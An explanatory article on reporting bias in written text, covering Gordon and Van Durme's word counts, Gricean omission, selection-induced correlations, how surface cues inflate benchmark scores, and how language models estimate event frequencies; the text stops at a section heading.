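# Reporting bias in text corpora and the surface cues it gives language models

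## What reporting bias is and how it can inflate a test score

Almost everyone has eyes and almost everyone has a spleen, but people write about eyes far more often. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured the difference with KNEXT, a program that extracts general claims from text. Of the claims it extracted from the same texts, almost a million were that a person may have eyes, and fewer than 1,600 were that a person may have a spleen. They used the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things occur in the world and how often people write about them.

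The gap matters because language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn largely from text that people wrote for other people. A model can pick up a false picture of the world from that text. It can also score well on a test by following patterns in the text, without the reasoning that the test's designers wanted to measure.

### Counting words and counting things

A corpus is a large collection of text that researchers use to count words or train a model. The simplest statistic to take from a corpus is an n-gram count, the number of times a given sequence of words appears in it. Gordon and Van Durme looked up phrases such as "my eyes" and "her spleen" in Google's counts from about a trillion words of web text, from around 2006. Eyes appeared 18,455,030 times and spleens 47,216 times, a ratio of about 390 to 1.

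In actual bodies the ratio is 1 to 1 (2 to 1, if one insists on counting each eye). A simple identity accounts for the difference:

mentions = real occurrences × reporting rate

The reporting rate is the number of written mentions per real occurrence. The identity is true by definition, so it cannot reveal what the rate is in any given case. Its use is in comparisons. For two things, 1 and 2:

mentions₁ / mentions₂ = (occurrences₁ / occurrences₂) × (rate₁ / rate₂)

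The ratio of counts matches the ratio of occurrences only when the two reporting rates are equal. The true numbers of eyes and spleens are common knowledge, so we can tell that nearly all of the 390 comes from the reporting rates. Usually nobody knows the true numbers, and a count of 390 to 1 could mean that one thing is much more common than the other, that people much prefer writing about it, or some mixture of the two.

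A bigger corpus does not help with this. If the corpus doubles and people write as they did before, both counts double and the ratio stays the same. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that the habits behind omissions in image captions likewise "do not change with scale". A bigger corpus does contain more mentions of rarely mentioned things, and 47,000 mentions of spleens may be enough for a model to learn that people have them.

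### Why people leave things out

The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) treated talk as a cooperative activity with unwritten rules. One of these, the maxim of quantity, is that speakers say as much as is needed and no more. Grice compared this to helping someone mend a car. If the job needs four screws, the helper should hand over four, not two or six. In the lecture *Bias in Text*, Rudinger (2017) gave the example of a student who is asked "What are you doing?" The student may answer "Reading a paper for class", but not "Breathing, and occasionally blinking", even though the student is doing those things too.

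Grice was not sure about the "no more" half of the maxim. Saying too much might be a waste of time rather than a breach of cooperation, and a separate maxim, "Be relevant", might already cover it. For reporting bias it hardly matters which maxim applies, since people leave out the obvious either way. Gordon and Van Durme added a second cause, which has little to do with linguistics. People write about what interests them and their readers, whether or not it is common.

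### What a model learns from text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More exactly, it assigns a probability to every possible next word. The oldest kind calculates these probabilities directly from n-gram counts. Current models use large neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before any training to follow instructions.

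During training, the model receives a stretch of real text and assigns probabilities to the next word. The training procedure then adjusts the network to make the actual next word more probable in that context. The penalty for each prediction is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability that the model gave to the actual next word. The average penalty over a corpus is smallest when the model's probabilities in each context equal the frequencies of next words in the text.

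This procedure rewards a model for matching what people wrote, including their selection of what to report, and never compares the text with the world. McMilin (2022) expresses this formally in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*. Researchers would like a model to learn P(*Y* | *X*), the probability of an outcome *Y* given some information *X*, but it learns P(*Y* | *X*, *S* = 1), where *S* = 1 means that the case made it into the dataset.

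A model trained on text does not necessarily reproduce what the text over-reports as a general claim, because it matches the text context by context. Someone who writes "Most bananas are" is about to state what is typical, while someone who fills the gap in "a … banana" often has a reason to mention a colour at all. A model can match the text in both contexts, so a raw count of "green banana" does not determine what the model will answer about bananas in general. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* that very large text-only models overcome some of the biases in neighbouring words.

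Omissions can even be informative. Hardly anyone writes "I have two cats. I have a cat", because the second sentence adds nothing to the first. The rarity of such pairs is a clue to entailment, the relation in which one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) tests this idea in a miniature world with three possible states and seven possible utterances. The researchers trained very simple models on text generated by simulated speakers who followed Grice's principles, and recovered entailments from the models' predictions at better than chance.

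Writers tend to follow the maxim of quantity, but they sometimes state what their readers could have worked out. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, searched books, news, Wikipedia, reviews and online answers for sentences that already followed from the five sentences before them. Such sentences made up between 0.24% and 1.88% of the text, depending on the source. They roughly estimate that a speaker who always avoided redundancy would produce such sentences at most a few times in 100,000.

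### How selection creates a correlation

Leaving things out distorts more than totals. It can also link two properties that have nothing to do with each other. Here is an invented example. Of 1,000 events, property A holds in 10% and property B holds in 10%, independently:

| Invented example | B holds | B does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 10 | 90 |
| **A does not hold** | 90 | 810 |

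In this world A carries no information about B, which holds in 10% of the events with A (10 of 100) and in 10% of the events without it (90 of 900). Now suppose that people report an event only if it has A or B. The 810 events with neither go unreported, which leaves 190. B still holds in 10% of the 100 reported events with A, but it holds in all 90 reported events without A, because those were reported only if they had B. Anyone who learned only from the reports would conclude that A makes B much less likely, which is true of the reported events but not of all events.

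A less strict filter can also create the link. If people wrote up 90% of the events with A or B and 10% of the others (again invented figures), B would hold in 10% of the reported events with A and in 50% of those without. In this example the link vanishes only if the reporting rate is the product of one factor for A and another for B. For instance, A and B might each triple the rate, and the two together would multiply it by nine. There is no particular reason to expect reporting rates to follow this pattern.

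Statisticians call this collider bias. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* defines a collider as a variable that two other variables influence. Here, the collider is whether someone writes up an event.

McMilin tested for the effect in BERT and RoBERTa, two models from the late 2010s that fill in blanked-out words. Each test sentence had a blank in place of the pronoun, as in "… was a teenager, in 1953", with years ranging from 1801 to 2011. Roughly equal numbers of boys and girls were teenagers in each of those years. But both models had trained on Wikipedia, where the subject of a biography generally needed the means to become notable, and women's access to those means has grown over time. Both models gave female pronouns more probability as the year in the sentence got later, with a correlation above 0.75.

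McMilin assumes this explanation of who gets into Wikipedia, but a second comparison gives the general idea some support. RoBERTa's training text, unlike BERT's, included web pages that Reddit users had linked to. When McMilin put the names of Reddit forums into the sentences, ordered by their share of female commenters, the link between forum and pronoun was five to ten times weaker in BERT than in RoBERTa. McMilin wanted more robust testing before relying on that result.

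### Cues and who leaves them

The link between year and pronoun is a spurious correlation, meaning that it holds in the data for a reason other than the one the task requires and fails when conditions change. Researchers disagree about how widely to apply the term. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) apply it to every correlation between a single word and the right answer. They include even the correlation between "amazing" and a favourable film review, because a competent speaker knows that "amazing" can also appear in an unfavourable one.

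Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that such correlations are not all alike, using the example "the pizza was amazing". If the reviewers in a dataset like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with favourable reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review favourable, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. The correlation with "pizza" is the one likely to disappear when new reviewers prefer other food. Eisenstein concludes that separating harmful correlations from harmless ones takes knowledge of the task, not just counting. That seems right, and it is why the definition above mentions the reason the task requires.

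A surface cue is a feature of the wording, such as a familiar word pair, that predicts the answer without the reasoning under test. Some cues arise because writers of the training text repeatedly combine certain words, and a model trained on that text gives those combinations a high probability. Other cues, called annotation artifacts, come from the people who write the test items. Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, mention a well-known case. In entailment tests written by crowd workers, words like "not" tend to indicate that two sentences contradict each other, but they do not in text produced under more natural conditions. Adding "not" is presumably the fastest way for a worker to invent a contradiction.

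The two sources need different fixes. An annotation artifact is in the test itself, so researchers can find it by examining the items and remove it by rewriting them. A base model that has never trained on similar items has also had little chance to learn the artifact. A cue learned from the training text is in the model, so it remains when the model takes another test, however carefully that test is written.

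### The arithmetic of an inflated score

Whether a cue helps or hurts depends on the item. Suppose a quiz asks which of two body parts more people have, and a model always picks the one people write about more. The model is right on "eyes or a spine that glows", which is a cue-consistent item because following the surface cue gives the right answer. It is probably wrong on "a spleen or a beard", since more people have spleens but beards are surely written about more. An item like this, where following the cue gives the wrong answer, is called cue-inconsistent.

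Now take a test on which 80% of the items are cue-consistent and 20% are cue-inconsistent, and a model that answers 95% of the cue-consistent items correctly but only 40% of the cue-inconsistent ones. These numbers are invented too. The headline score is

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 40% = 84%

A balanced test, with equal numbers of both, would give the same model

0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 40% = 67.5%

The model has not changed, so the whole 16.5-point difference comes from the mix of items. The difference equals the share of cue-consistent items above one half (30 percentage points) multiplied by the accuracy gap between the two kinds of item (55 points). If the test is balanced, or if the model does equally well on both kinds, there is no inflation. The mix can also lower the score. With 20% cue-consistent items, the model would score 51%.

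The overall score also makes progress hard to judge. A newer model that answered every cue-consistent item correctly but still got only 40% of the others right would score 88%. The overall score would be higher, but the model would not have improved on the items where the cue misleads.

The 84% score is still correct, and it is the better forecast of how often the model will be right on questions with the same 80/20 mix. It is inflated when someone reads it as a measure of reasoning that works without the cue.

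A gap of 55 points also doesn't prove that the cue caused it, because the cue-inconsistent items might be harder. A better check is what Feder and colleagues call an invariance test, in which researchers change something that should not affect the answer and see whether the model's answer changes. Researchers also have to rule out contamination, where the model was trained on the test items. The literature review in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats high scores from spurious correlations as well documented and discusses contamination as a separate problem.

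Some tests take their answers from text, and a system can then score well almost entirely by favoring words that are common in text. One example comes from research on "scripts", the usual order of events in a situation such as a restaurant visit. The test takes the events that involve one character in a document, hides one of them, and scores a system on predicting it. Rudinger and colleagues found in 2015 that a plain language model trained on event sequences did far better than systems designed to pick out typical scripts. Those systems marked down verbs that are common everywhere in text, such as "say". The language model did not, which helped its score because "say" was often the hidden word.

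## Gordon and Van Durme's argument against trusting text counts

In 2013, many AI researchers were trying to give computers general knowledge about the world. A program that answers questions or makes plans needs facts such as "dropped glasses tend to break" and "people sleep most nights". Collecting these facts was so slow that researchers called it the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck".

One solution was to write the facts down by hand. Doug Lenat and Mary Shepherd began doing this in 1984 for a knowledge base called Cyc. Lenat (1995) described a plan to write a million axioms, enough for the system to start learning the rest itself. Many of Cyc's facts are too obvious for an encyclopedia. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) mentions two, that an apple will fall if you let go of it and that it is not bigger than a person.

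Most researchers preferred to extract facts from text automatically. Because text also contains mistakes, jokes and fiction, they usually treated a claim as more likely to be true the more often it appeared. Gordon and Van Durme agreed that this was reasonable up to a point. Their extraction program, KNEXT, produced 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth.

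But they doubted that counts were generally a good guide to whether a claim is reliable or how common something is. They drew on earlier work on KNEXT for the first point and on their own tables for the second.

### How KNEXT works and how good its claims are

Schubert's 2002 paper *Can We Derive General World Knowledge from Texts?* explained the idea behind KNEXT, which was to use a "largely untapped source" of knowledge that lies beneath what writers explicitly assert. The University of Rochester's *Deriving General World Knowledge from Texts and Taxonomies, Featuring the KNEXT System* gives the example "He entered the house through its open door". The sentence is about one man and one house, but it suggests that people can enter houses, that houses have doors and that doors can be open.

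*Open Knowledge Extraction through Compositional Language Processing* (Van Durme and Schubert, 2008) describes how KNEXT extracts claims like these. KNEXT first works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. It then uses eighty rules to turn the phrases into logical formulas, starting with the smallest phrases and building up to the whole sentence. Along the way, it drops details and replaces names with general categories, so a clause about the Spanish people and Franco becomes "Persons may want to be rid of a dictator". Finally, it filters out empty or malformed formulas and translates the rest into rough English.

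Nearly every claim KNEXT extracts contains "may" or "can", because a single sentence shows only that something is possible. "A person may have a spleen" leaves open whether everyone has one or hardly anyone does. Anyone who wants to make a stronger claim needs more information, and may be tempted to use the number of times KNEXT extracted the weak one.

Van Durme and Schubert tested whether the number of times KNEXT extracted a claim indicated the claim's quality. They rated 480 claims from web text, 60 from each of eight frequency bands ranging from one extraction to thousands. Claims extracted at least twice got better ratings than those extracted once, but additional extractions beyond two made almost no difference.

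One probable reason is that some errors repeat. A common phrase can produce the same false claim every time it appears, while a typing mistake seldom produces the same one twice. KNEXT extracted "Lies may be true" from the film title *True Lies*, and it took "when pigs fly" to mean that pigs may fly. Gordon and Van Durme suggested counting only distinct texts, or giving more weight to a claim that appears in different constructions.

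A model called Urns refined simple counts by considering how many extractions there were of each type. The phrase "countries such as Washington" had 31 hits on the web, and "throwable objects such as bean bags" had 3. But people write about countries so often that 31 hits is weak support, so Urns should rate the bean bags as more probable. Gordon and Van Durme pointed out that Urns was designed for particular facts, such as the year of Einstein's birth, and not for judging how widely a generalization holds. It also needed a fairly large sample for each relation, but much common-sense knowledge appears only a handful of times even in web-sized collections.

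### Everyone born before 1900 was famous

Gordon and Van Durme illustrated the danger with a story Lenat told in an interview. Cyc once inferred that anyone with a birth date before 1900 must have been famous, since its records of earlier times contained only famous people.

People had built Cyc's knowledge largely by hand, and the error came from whom they chose to enter, not from a program counting words on the web. Nobody bothers to enter an obscure farmer from 1850. In McMilin's notation for selection effects, Cyc had data on P(famous | born before 1900, *S* = 1), where *S* = 1 means that somebody had entered the person, and treated it as P(famous | born before 1900). More entries chosen the same way would have made the wrong conclusion look better supported.

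### The counts

Gordon and Van Durme's main evidence came from comparing things whose real frequencies are roughly known, using Google's trillion-word web counts and 73 million distinct KNEXT claims from books, news, Wikipedia and blogs.

The gap between eyes and spleens is one of several among body parts. Brains appear 3,277,326 times and livers 246,937 times, a ratio of 13 to 1, although people have one of each. The ratio of eyes to spleens is 390 to 1 in the Google counts and higher in KNEXT's, at about 600 to 1. A dictionary or a hand-built database could easily supply the missing organs, but Gordon and Van Durme worried that if counts are this wrong about body parts, they are probably also wrong about subtler knowledge that nobody has thought to list.

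They then looked at actions and events:

| Word or phrase | Google count | KNEXT count |
|---|---|---|
| breathed | 725,034 | 41,215 |
| murdered | 2,843,529 | 16,890 |
| hugged | 610,040 | 11,453 |
| inhaled | 984,613 | 5,617 |
| exhaled | 168,985 | 4,052 |
| was late | 368,922 | 31,168 |
| was on time | 23,997 | 14 |
| spoke | 11,577,917 | 372,042 |
| blinked | 390,692 | 21,973 |
| laughed | 3,904,519 | 179,395 |

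The table's two columns put murder and breathing in opposite orders. In the Google counts, "murdered" appears almost four times as often as "breathed" and nearly five times as often as "hugged". But KNEXT extracted 2.4 times as many instances of the claim that a person may breathe as of the claim that a person may murder someone. A popular summary of the table, that people write about murder more than breathing, therefore fits only the Google counts.

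Neither column accurately measures what people write about. Google's figure counts a single word form, so "murdered" includes "was murdered" and "the murdered man", while "breathed" leaves out "breathing" and "breathes". KNEXT discards a murder claim if it has no victim. In a 2014 doctoral thesis, *Inferential Commonsense Knowledge from Text*, Gordon added that the grammar software systematically misclassified "murdered" as a passive verb, even in a sentence as simple as "Brutus murdered Cæsar". This error is part of the reason KNEXT's murder count is low.

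The argument holds for either column. A person takes thousands of breaths a day, and very few people ever murder anyone. Compared with the real ratio, 2.4 to 1 in favor of breathing is almost as wrong as 4 to 1 against it. Researchers have since repeated the comparison on neural language models.

People inhale and exhale about equally often, so the counts for "inhaled" and "exhaled" are a useful check. "Inhaled" appears nearly 6 times as often as "exhaled" in the Google counts, but only 1.4 times as often in KNEXT's. Part of the Google gap probably comes from the word's ambiguity rather than reporting bias, since phrases like "inhaled steroids" describe a drug and not a person breathing in.

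The same caution applies to lateness. "Was late" appears 15 times as often as "was on time", but some of those matches must be unrelated to punctuality, as in "It was late and the streets were empty". KNEXT's ratio is more than 2,000 to 1, though it rests on only 14 cases of people being on time. It's hard to believe that people are late 15 times as often as they are on time, but nobody knows the true ratio.

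Races are a clearer case because most have at least as many losers as winners. "Won the race" appears 66,011 times and "lost the race" 10,430 times. People may avoid the word "lost" out of kindness, so Gordon and Van Durme also counted neutral phrases such as "ran in the race" and "entered the race", which together appear 22,512 times, about a third as often as "won the race". The Academy Awards have more nominees than winners, but "won the academy award" appears 15,098 times and "nominated for the academy award" only 4,551.

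Gordon's thesis also compared cities by the number of Google results for "lives in" followed by the city's name. The counts differed greatly from the cities' populations, especially in non-English-speaking countries, where cities had fewer mentions than residents. New York's count was also low compared with those of London, Toronto and Detroit. Gordon suggested that this was because New Yorkers tend to name their borough or neighborhood, or just write "New York", which could mean the city or the state.

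### Working out the reporting rate for crashes

For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme had official US figures to set beside the text. They gave the number of crashes in 2006, the miles traveled, and the Google counts for phrases such as "car crash" and "plane accident". Dividing mentions by crashes gives a reporting rate for each vehicle. The rates and per-mile figures below come from their numbers:

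| | Car | Motorcycle | Plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crashes in 2006 | 4,341,688 | 101,474 | 83 |
| Mentions in the text | 1,748,832 | 269,158 | 603,933 |
| Mentions per crash | 0.4 | 2.7 | about 7,300 |
| Crashes per million miles | 2.6 | 8.2 | 0.013 |
| Mentions per million miles | 1.0 | 22 | 91 |

On these figures, a plane crash gets about 18,000 times as many mentions as a car crash. A program that had the mileage figures but estimated the number of crashes from text would rank planes as the most dangerous per mile, almost 90 times worse than cars. In reality, cars crashed about 200 times as often per mile as planes. The program would correctly rank motorcycles as more dangerous than cars, but by a factor of about 21 when the true figure is 3.

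These rates shouldn't be taken literally. Google collected the text around 2006, but people wrote it over many years and about crashes in many countries, while the official figures cover one country in one year. If the text covered ten years of crashes of every kind, all three rates would be ten times too high, but the ratios between them would stay the same. The coverage is probably uneven, though, because people write about famous plane crashes for decades. A total of 83 also looks too low to include small private planes, whose crashes people describe in the same words. The search also missed car crashes that people described in other ways, such as "I crashed on the way to work".

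All these problems exaggerate the gap between planes and cars. But if the text covers just the one year of car crashes, it would have to cover about 1.5 million plane crashes to bring planes down to the same rate of 0.4 mentions per crash. The figure of 18,000 may be far too high, but the error would have to be very large to eliminate the gap.

### What people choose to write about

Gordon and Van Durme offered five hypotheses about what gets into text. The most familiar, which follows from Grice's maxim of quantity, is that the more people expect something, the less likely they are to make it the main point of a sentence. People mention a blue pencil or a man with one leg, but seldom a yellow pencil or a man with two. They are also less likely to state a consequence that is expected. "I paid for the book and then I owned it" sounds odd because paying for a book normally makes you its owner,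 whereas "I crashed my car. It was totalled" sounds fine because the damage could have been slight.

People also report what they value, even when it is unsurprising. After a forest fire, reporters give the number of homes destroyed and people killed, but not the number of chipmunks killed, because most readers care less about that. Mentions of hair color show both tendencies. "Brown hair" appears 594,997 times in the Google counts because people like to describe each other, even when the detail is common. "Red hair" appears 382,989 times, far more than you would expect from how few people have it.

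So something unusual can still go unmentioned if nobody cares about it. Gordon and Van Durme's example is a scratch on the left bicep, which may be rarer than pregnancy but is hardly ever written about.

They also expected reporting bias to vary with the kind of text. Sports pages over-report games compared with crimes, and a celebrity tabloid and the *Wall Street Journal* over-report different things. If so, an event has no single reporting rate, and adding sports pages to a corpus would change the counts even if nothing in the world had changed.

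Their last hypothesis is that people never state some basic knowledge. For example, an object can't be in two places at once, people can't walk through walls, and someone who dies becomes dead. Gordon and Van Durme suggested that people are born with such knowledge or learn it by handling things before they can talk. "Never" is too strong, since their own paper and many works of philosophy state these facts. But people have almost no reason to write them down, so a bigger corpus helps much less with them than with spleens.

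The paper illustrates these hypotheses but doesn't test them. Together, they could also explain opposite results. If "breathed" had outnumbered "murdered", one could have said that people mention breathing because they value it. A proper test would need a separate measure of how expected or valued each thing is, taken before looking at the counts.

### Getting around the problem

Gordon and Van Durme saw no complete solution to reporting bias, but they thought some kinds of sentence were better evidence than others. One kind contains a presupposition, something the speaker takes for granted. Nobody needs to say that people have two legs, but "Both my legs hurt" presupposes it. Similarly, "I forgot the money to buy groceries" presupposes that people use money to buy things.

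Another source is disconfirmed expectations. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" contains "but" because the speaker expected the glass to break. A program that collects such sentences can learn that dropped glasses often break, even though each sentence is about a glass that didn't.

People also imply what is normal by mentioning an exception. "The tree had no branches" is worth saying only if trees usually have some. "Molly handed me a blue pencil" is less informative, since it shows at most that pencils aren't always blue, not what color they usually are.

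Speakers sometimes mention ordinary facts just to identify someone, as in "the man I met yesterday". The bias affects these mentions too. Gordon and Van Durme found many more references to a "plane that crashed" than to a "plane that landed".

Gordon and Schubert had already tried one of these ideas in *Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies* (2012), which aimed to learn from text how often people do everyday things. People write "Bob hasn't slept in two days" but not "Bob hasn't slept in two hours", presumably because two days is a long time to go without sleep. Gordon and Schubert's program counted such sentences, direct statements such as "every week", and reports of the last or next time, such as "walked the dog yesterday". It then chose a frequency ranging from hourly to yearly. Because people exaggerate, it was designed to prefer days when some writers claimed not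 to have slept for days and others for years.

Two judges rated 200 of the program's results on a scale where 1 meant that they agreed with the claim, 3 that they were unsure and 5 that they disagreed. The average was about 2.45. The judges also rated a method that answered "daily" every time, and gave it 3.06 and 3.51. The program did better than that, but its average still fell between "lean towards agreement" and "unsure". The judges also thought that about 30 of 100 activities the program had marked as not regular could reasonably count as regular.

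This method still relies on counting, but it works better because it counts phrases that people use only when they have a certain expectation, and that expectation is what the researchers wanted to learn. Gordon and Van Durme also suggested looking beyond text. Researchers could pay people to rate how common things are, and they could use programs to analyze video, which shows people blinking and breathing whether or not anyone finds it worth reporting.

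They also conceded that biased counts are sometimes the right ones to use. A program that parses sentences should use counts of how often "cat" is the subject of "meow" in writing, not how often cats actually meow. The bias can even help a program choose which inferences to make. From the fact that John is a person, it could infer that he has skin cells, which is true but almost always useless. It would be more useful to infer that he probably has a job and lives somewhere, and these are the sorts of things people write about.

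The paper ends with Gordon and Van Durme's conjecture that, at worst, reporting bias may set an upper bound on how much human knowledge can be learned from text. They invited other researchers to show that the bias wasn't a real problem. Their own remedies already count against the strongest version of the conjecture, since a sentence like "Both my legs hurt" can teach that people have two legs even if nobody says so. How low the bound is depends on how much unstated knowledge can be inferred from what people write.

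### Learning from what writers leave out

Writers who follow Grice's maxims leave out what their readers can infer, so an omission can be informative, which it would not be if writers omitted facts at random. The later theory that a model could learn entailments from which sentences people write together relies on the same idea.

Two years before Gordon and Van Durme's paper, Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues turned this into a working method in *Inverting Grice’s Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions*. One of their examples is a news sentence saying that Denver won an American football game and that Kansas City was playing away. It leaves out that Kansas City lost and that Denver was at home, because any reader can work that out.

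Gordon and Van Durme added a rule that Grice had not discussed, that writers should not mislead readers by leaving something out. News stories describe someone as "an Egyptian-born Canadian" because a reader who learned only of the birth in Egypt would assume Egyptian citizenship. On this view, writers skip a fact when it matches what readers would assume and mention it when it doesn't.

The program first proposes rules about the world, such as "if one team lost, the other won". It pairs each with a rule about writing, such as "if the writer names the loser, the writer doesn't name the winner". Each rule has a weight. The program uses the current weights to guess the missing facts, adjusts the weights to fit the guesses, and repeats these steps until the weights settle. Sorower and colleagues compared it with a standard method that treats omissions as random.

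The omissions in the football stories didn't look random. If a writer mentions each of two facts independently with probability *p*, the chance of mentioning exactly one is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 50%. In the 55 test games, 98.2% of the records named exactly one of the winner and the loser. Sorower and colleagues' program filled in every game that a system with the correct rules could have, while the standard method filled in half.

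Their study of hijacked ships shows how omissions can mislead. They collected 41 news stories and noted whether each named the owner's country, the country whose flag the ship flew, or both. Sixteen stories named both, and the countries differed in 14. Someone who looked only at those 16 stories would conclude that owner and flag differ 88% of the time. But if reporters mention both countries mainly when they differ, the other 25 ships probably had an owner and a flag from the same country, and the two differ in only 14 of 41 cases, or 34%.

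The program drew the second conclusion, giving a probability of 1.000 to the answers that the researchers expected for the missing countries, where the standard method gave about 0.5. That seems too confident. Many merchant ships fly a foreign flag, and a reporter might leave the flag out because it doesn't matter to the story. Gordon and Van Durme's point about trivial facts applies here, since writers can omit a fact either because readers can guess it or because nobody cares about it. *Inverting Grice's Maxims* doesn't report checking the missing countries against a shipping register, which would have shown whether the program was right.

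Gordon and Van Durme thought this work solved part of the problem. It handled cases where one fact implies another and researchers have a good idea of when writers would mention each. It was also hard to scale, because computing time grew exponentially with the number of related facts.

### Inferring sizes and weights from verbs

In *Verb Physics*, Forbes and Choi (2017) made a broader attempt to recover unstated knowledge from the way people describe actions. For example, people rarely write "My house is bigger than me", but they do write that someone entered a house, and a person can only enter something bigger than they are.

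Forbes and Choi chose 100 common verbs and split them into 813 patterns, such as "x threw y". For each pattern they asked how x and y compare in size, weight, strength, rigidity and speed. If x threw y, then x is probably bigger and heavier than y, and y is moving faster. They asked the same questions about 3,656 pairs of objects, such as a person and a basketball. They collected reference answers from crowd workers and kept only those on which at least two-thirds agreed.

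The method links the two kinds of question. If the text contains enough cases of people throwing basketballs, the program connects "x threw y" with the pair "person, basketball" and pushes both toward the same answer. If it already has the answer that people are bigger than basketballs, it becomes more likely to infer that throwers are bigger than what they throw. If people in the text also throw stones, it becomes more likely to infer that people are bigger than stones, even though nobody has written that down. Other links connect similar verbs, similar objects and related properties, such as size and weight. The program passes estimates back and forth along all these links before it produces its final answers.

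It needs some correct answers to start from. In each test, Forbes and Choi supplied 5% of the answers of the kind that the program had to predict, plus either 5% or 20% of the other kind. The strongest rival was a simpler program that used word vectors, lists of numbers that summarize which words appear near each other in text. The table gives the accuracy on held-out questions, averaged over the five properties:

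| Method | What verbs imply | How objects compare |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33% | 33% |
| Always the most common answer | 44% | 51% |
| Word vectors | 66% | 66% |
| Linked method, 5% of the other answers | 65% | 66% |
| Linked method, 20% of the other answers | 75% | 70% |

Both programs did much better than guessing, so text clearly contains information about sizes and weights that people seldom state. The evidence for the linked method itself is weaker. It did no better than word vectors with few starting answers, and gained nine points on verbs and four on objects with more. But it then had human answers that the word-vector program lacked, which may account for some of the gain.

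The gain was also uneven. The linked method scored 74% on the sizes that verbs imply, compared with 55% for word vectors. It scored 87% on speed, one point below the 88% from always giving the most common answer.

Some of the mistakes came from verbs that people use in more than one way. Someone who catches a runner is faster than the runner, but someone who catches a baseball is slower than the ball. The program used the first meaning, while the crowd workers had the second in mind. Other sentences use a verb in a non-physical sense, such as a government containing a revolution, where it isn't obvious which is bigger.

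## Language models' estimates of how often things happen

Gordon and Van Durme wrote about programs that count phrases. Neural language models combine information from many contexts, so a model might learn that people breathe constantly even though few sentences mention it. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested this by repeating parts of the 2013 work on the models of the time. They concluded that the models had learned some facts people seldom state. They also concluded that the frequency of rare and newsworthy events was exaggerated even more in the models' estimates than in the text, though their figures only partly support this.

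### Breathing, thinking and being murdered

Shwartz and Choi listed about twenty things that people do or undergo and used mostly US statistics to estimate how many times each happens in an average lifetime. A person takes 23,040 breaths a day, or about 660 million in a lifetime. Murder accounts for 1 in 229 deaths, which gives about 0.004 murders per lifetime. Shwartz and Choi converted these figures into shares of the total, then did the same with Google's counts for phrases such as "person is breathing".

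For the models, they used sentence openings such as "The person is". BERT and RoBERTa filled in a blank for the next word, while GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, continued the sentence. Each action received the highest score that any of the openings gave it. The table shows some of the resulting shares:

| Action | Real share | N-grams | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 52.6% | 9.2% | 17.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
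| Breathing | 24.2% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 0.03% |
| Blinking | 12.6% | 0.07% | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Eating | 0.003% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| Getting married | under 0.0001% | 0.5% | 5.4% | 22.6% | 0.06% |
| Dying | under 0.0001% | 15.5% | 3.7% | 16.6% | 1.4% |
| Being arrested | under 0.0001% | 5.1% | 0.5% | 9.9% | 0.3% |
| Being murdered | under 0.0001% | 3.0% | 5.2% | 7.9% | 0.1% |

The n-grams and all three models underestimated the frequency of thinking, breathing and blinking, and overestimated that of everything else in the table. They also all ranked murder as more frequent than breathing.

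To compare the columns as a whole, Shwartz and Choi used KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of shares is from another. If *P* is the real share of an action and *Q* is the estimated share, the divergence is

the sum over all actions of *P* × ln(*P* / *Q*)

The divergence is zero when the two sets match. Breathing, for example, adds 0.242 × ln(0.242 / 0.0035), or about 1.0, to the divergence for n-grams. The published totals are 2.94 for n-grams, 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. A total of 2.94 means that n-grams give a typical real action about a nineteenth of its true share, while BERT and GPT-2, at 3.77, give it about a forty-third.

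BERT may well have done better than simple counting, although on these totals all three models did worse. BERT's total doesn't match the scores in the paper's appendix, where BERT is closer to reality than the n-grams on thinking, breathing and blinking. Recalculating from the appendix gives about 1.6 for BERT and 2.6 for the n-grams, assuming that talking, which the appendix leaves out, gets the remaining share. The same calculation reproduces the published totals for RoBERTa and GPT-2 if one skips blinking, on which both scored zero, because a zero would make the divergence infinite.

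The measure also depends almost entirely on a few very frequent actions, because it weights each action by its real share of the total. Overestimating a rare action such as murder affects the result only by leaving a smaller share for frequent ones such as breathing. Thinking makes up more than half of the real total, and its figure of 50,000 times a day comes from the website Subliminal Pro. The units are also uneven, since a single blink counts as much as a whole night's sleep.

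The evidence that models amplify the bias in text is mixed. The list has 13 events that happen fewer than twice in an average life, from getting married to being abandoned as a baby. RoBERTa gave a larger share than the n-grams did to 11 of them, BERT to 8, and GPT-2 to none. Shwartz and Choi suggested that BERT overestimated dying because it had trained on Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. BERT did overestimate dying compared with real life, but its share was only about a quarter of the n-gram share. Their suggestion that RoBERTa picked up murders and arrests from the web fits the numbers better.

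Another reason to doubt GPT-2's results is that its ten most probable verbs, starting with "let", "see" and "make", were the same after "The person" as after "The person is", with identical scores. This would be very unlikely if the model were responding to the wording.

### What a completion can and can't show

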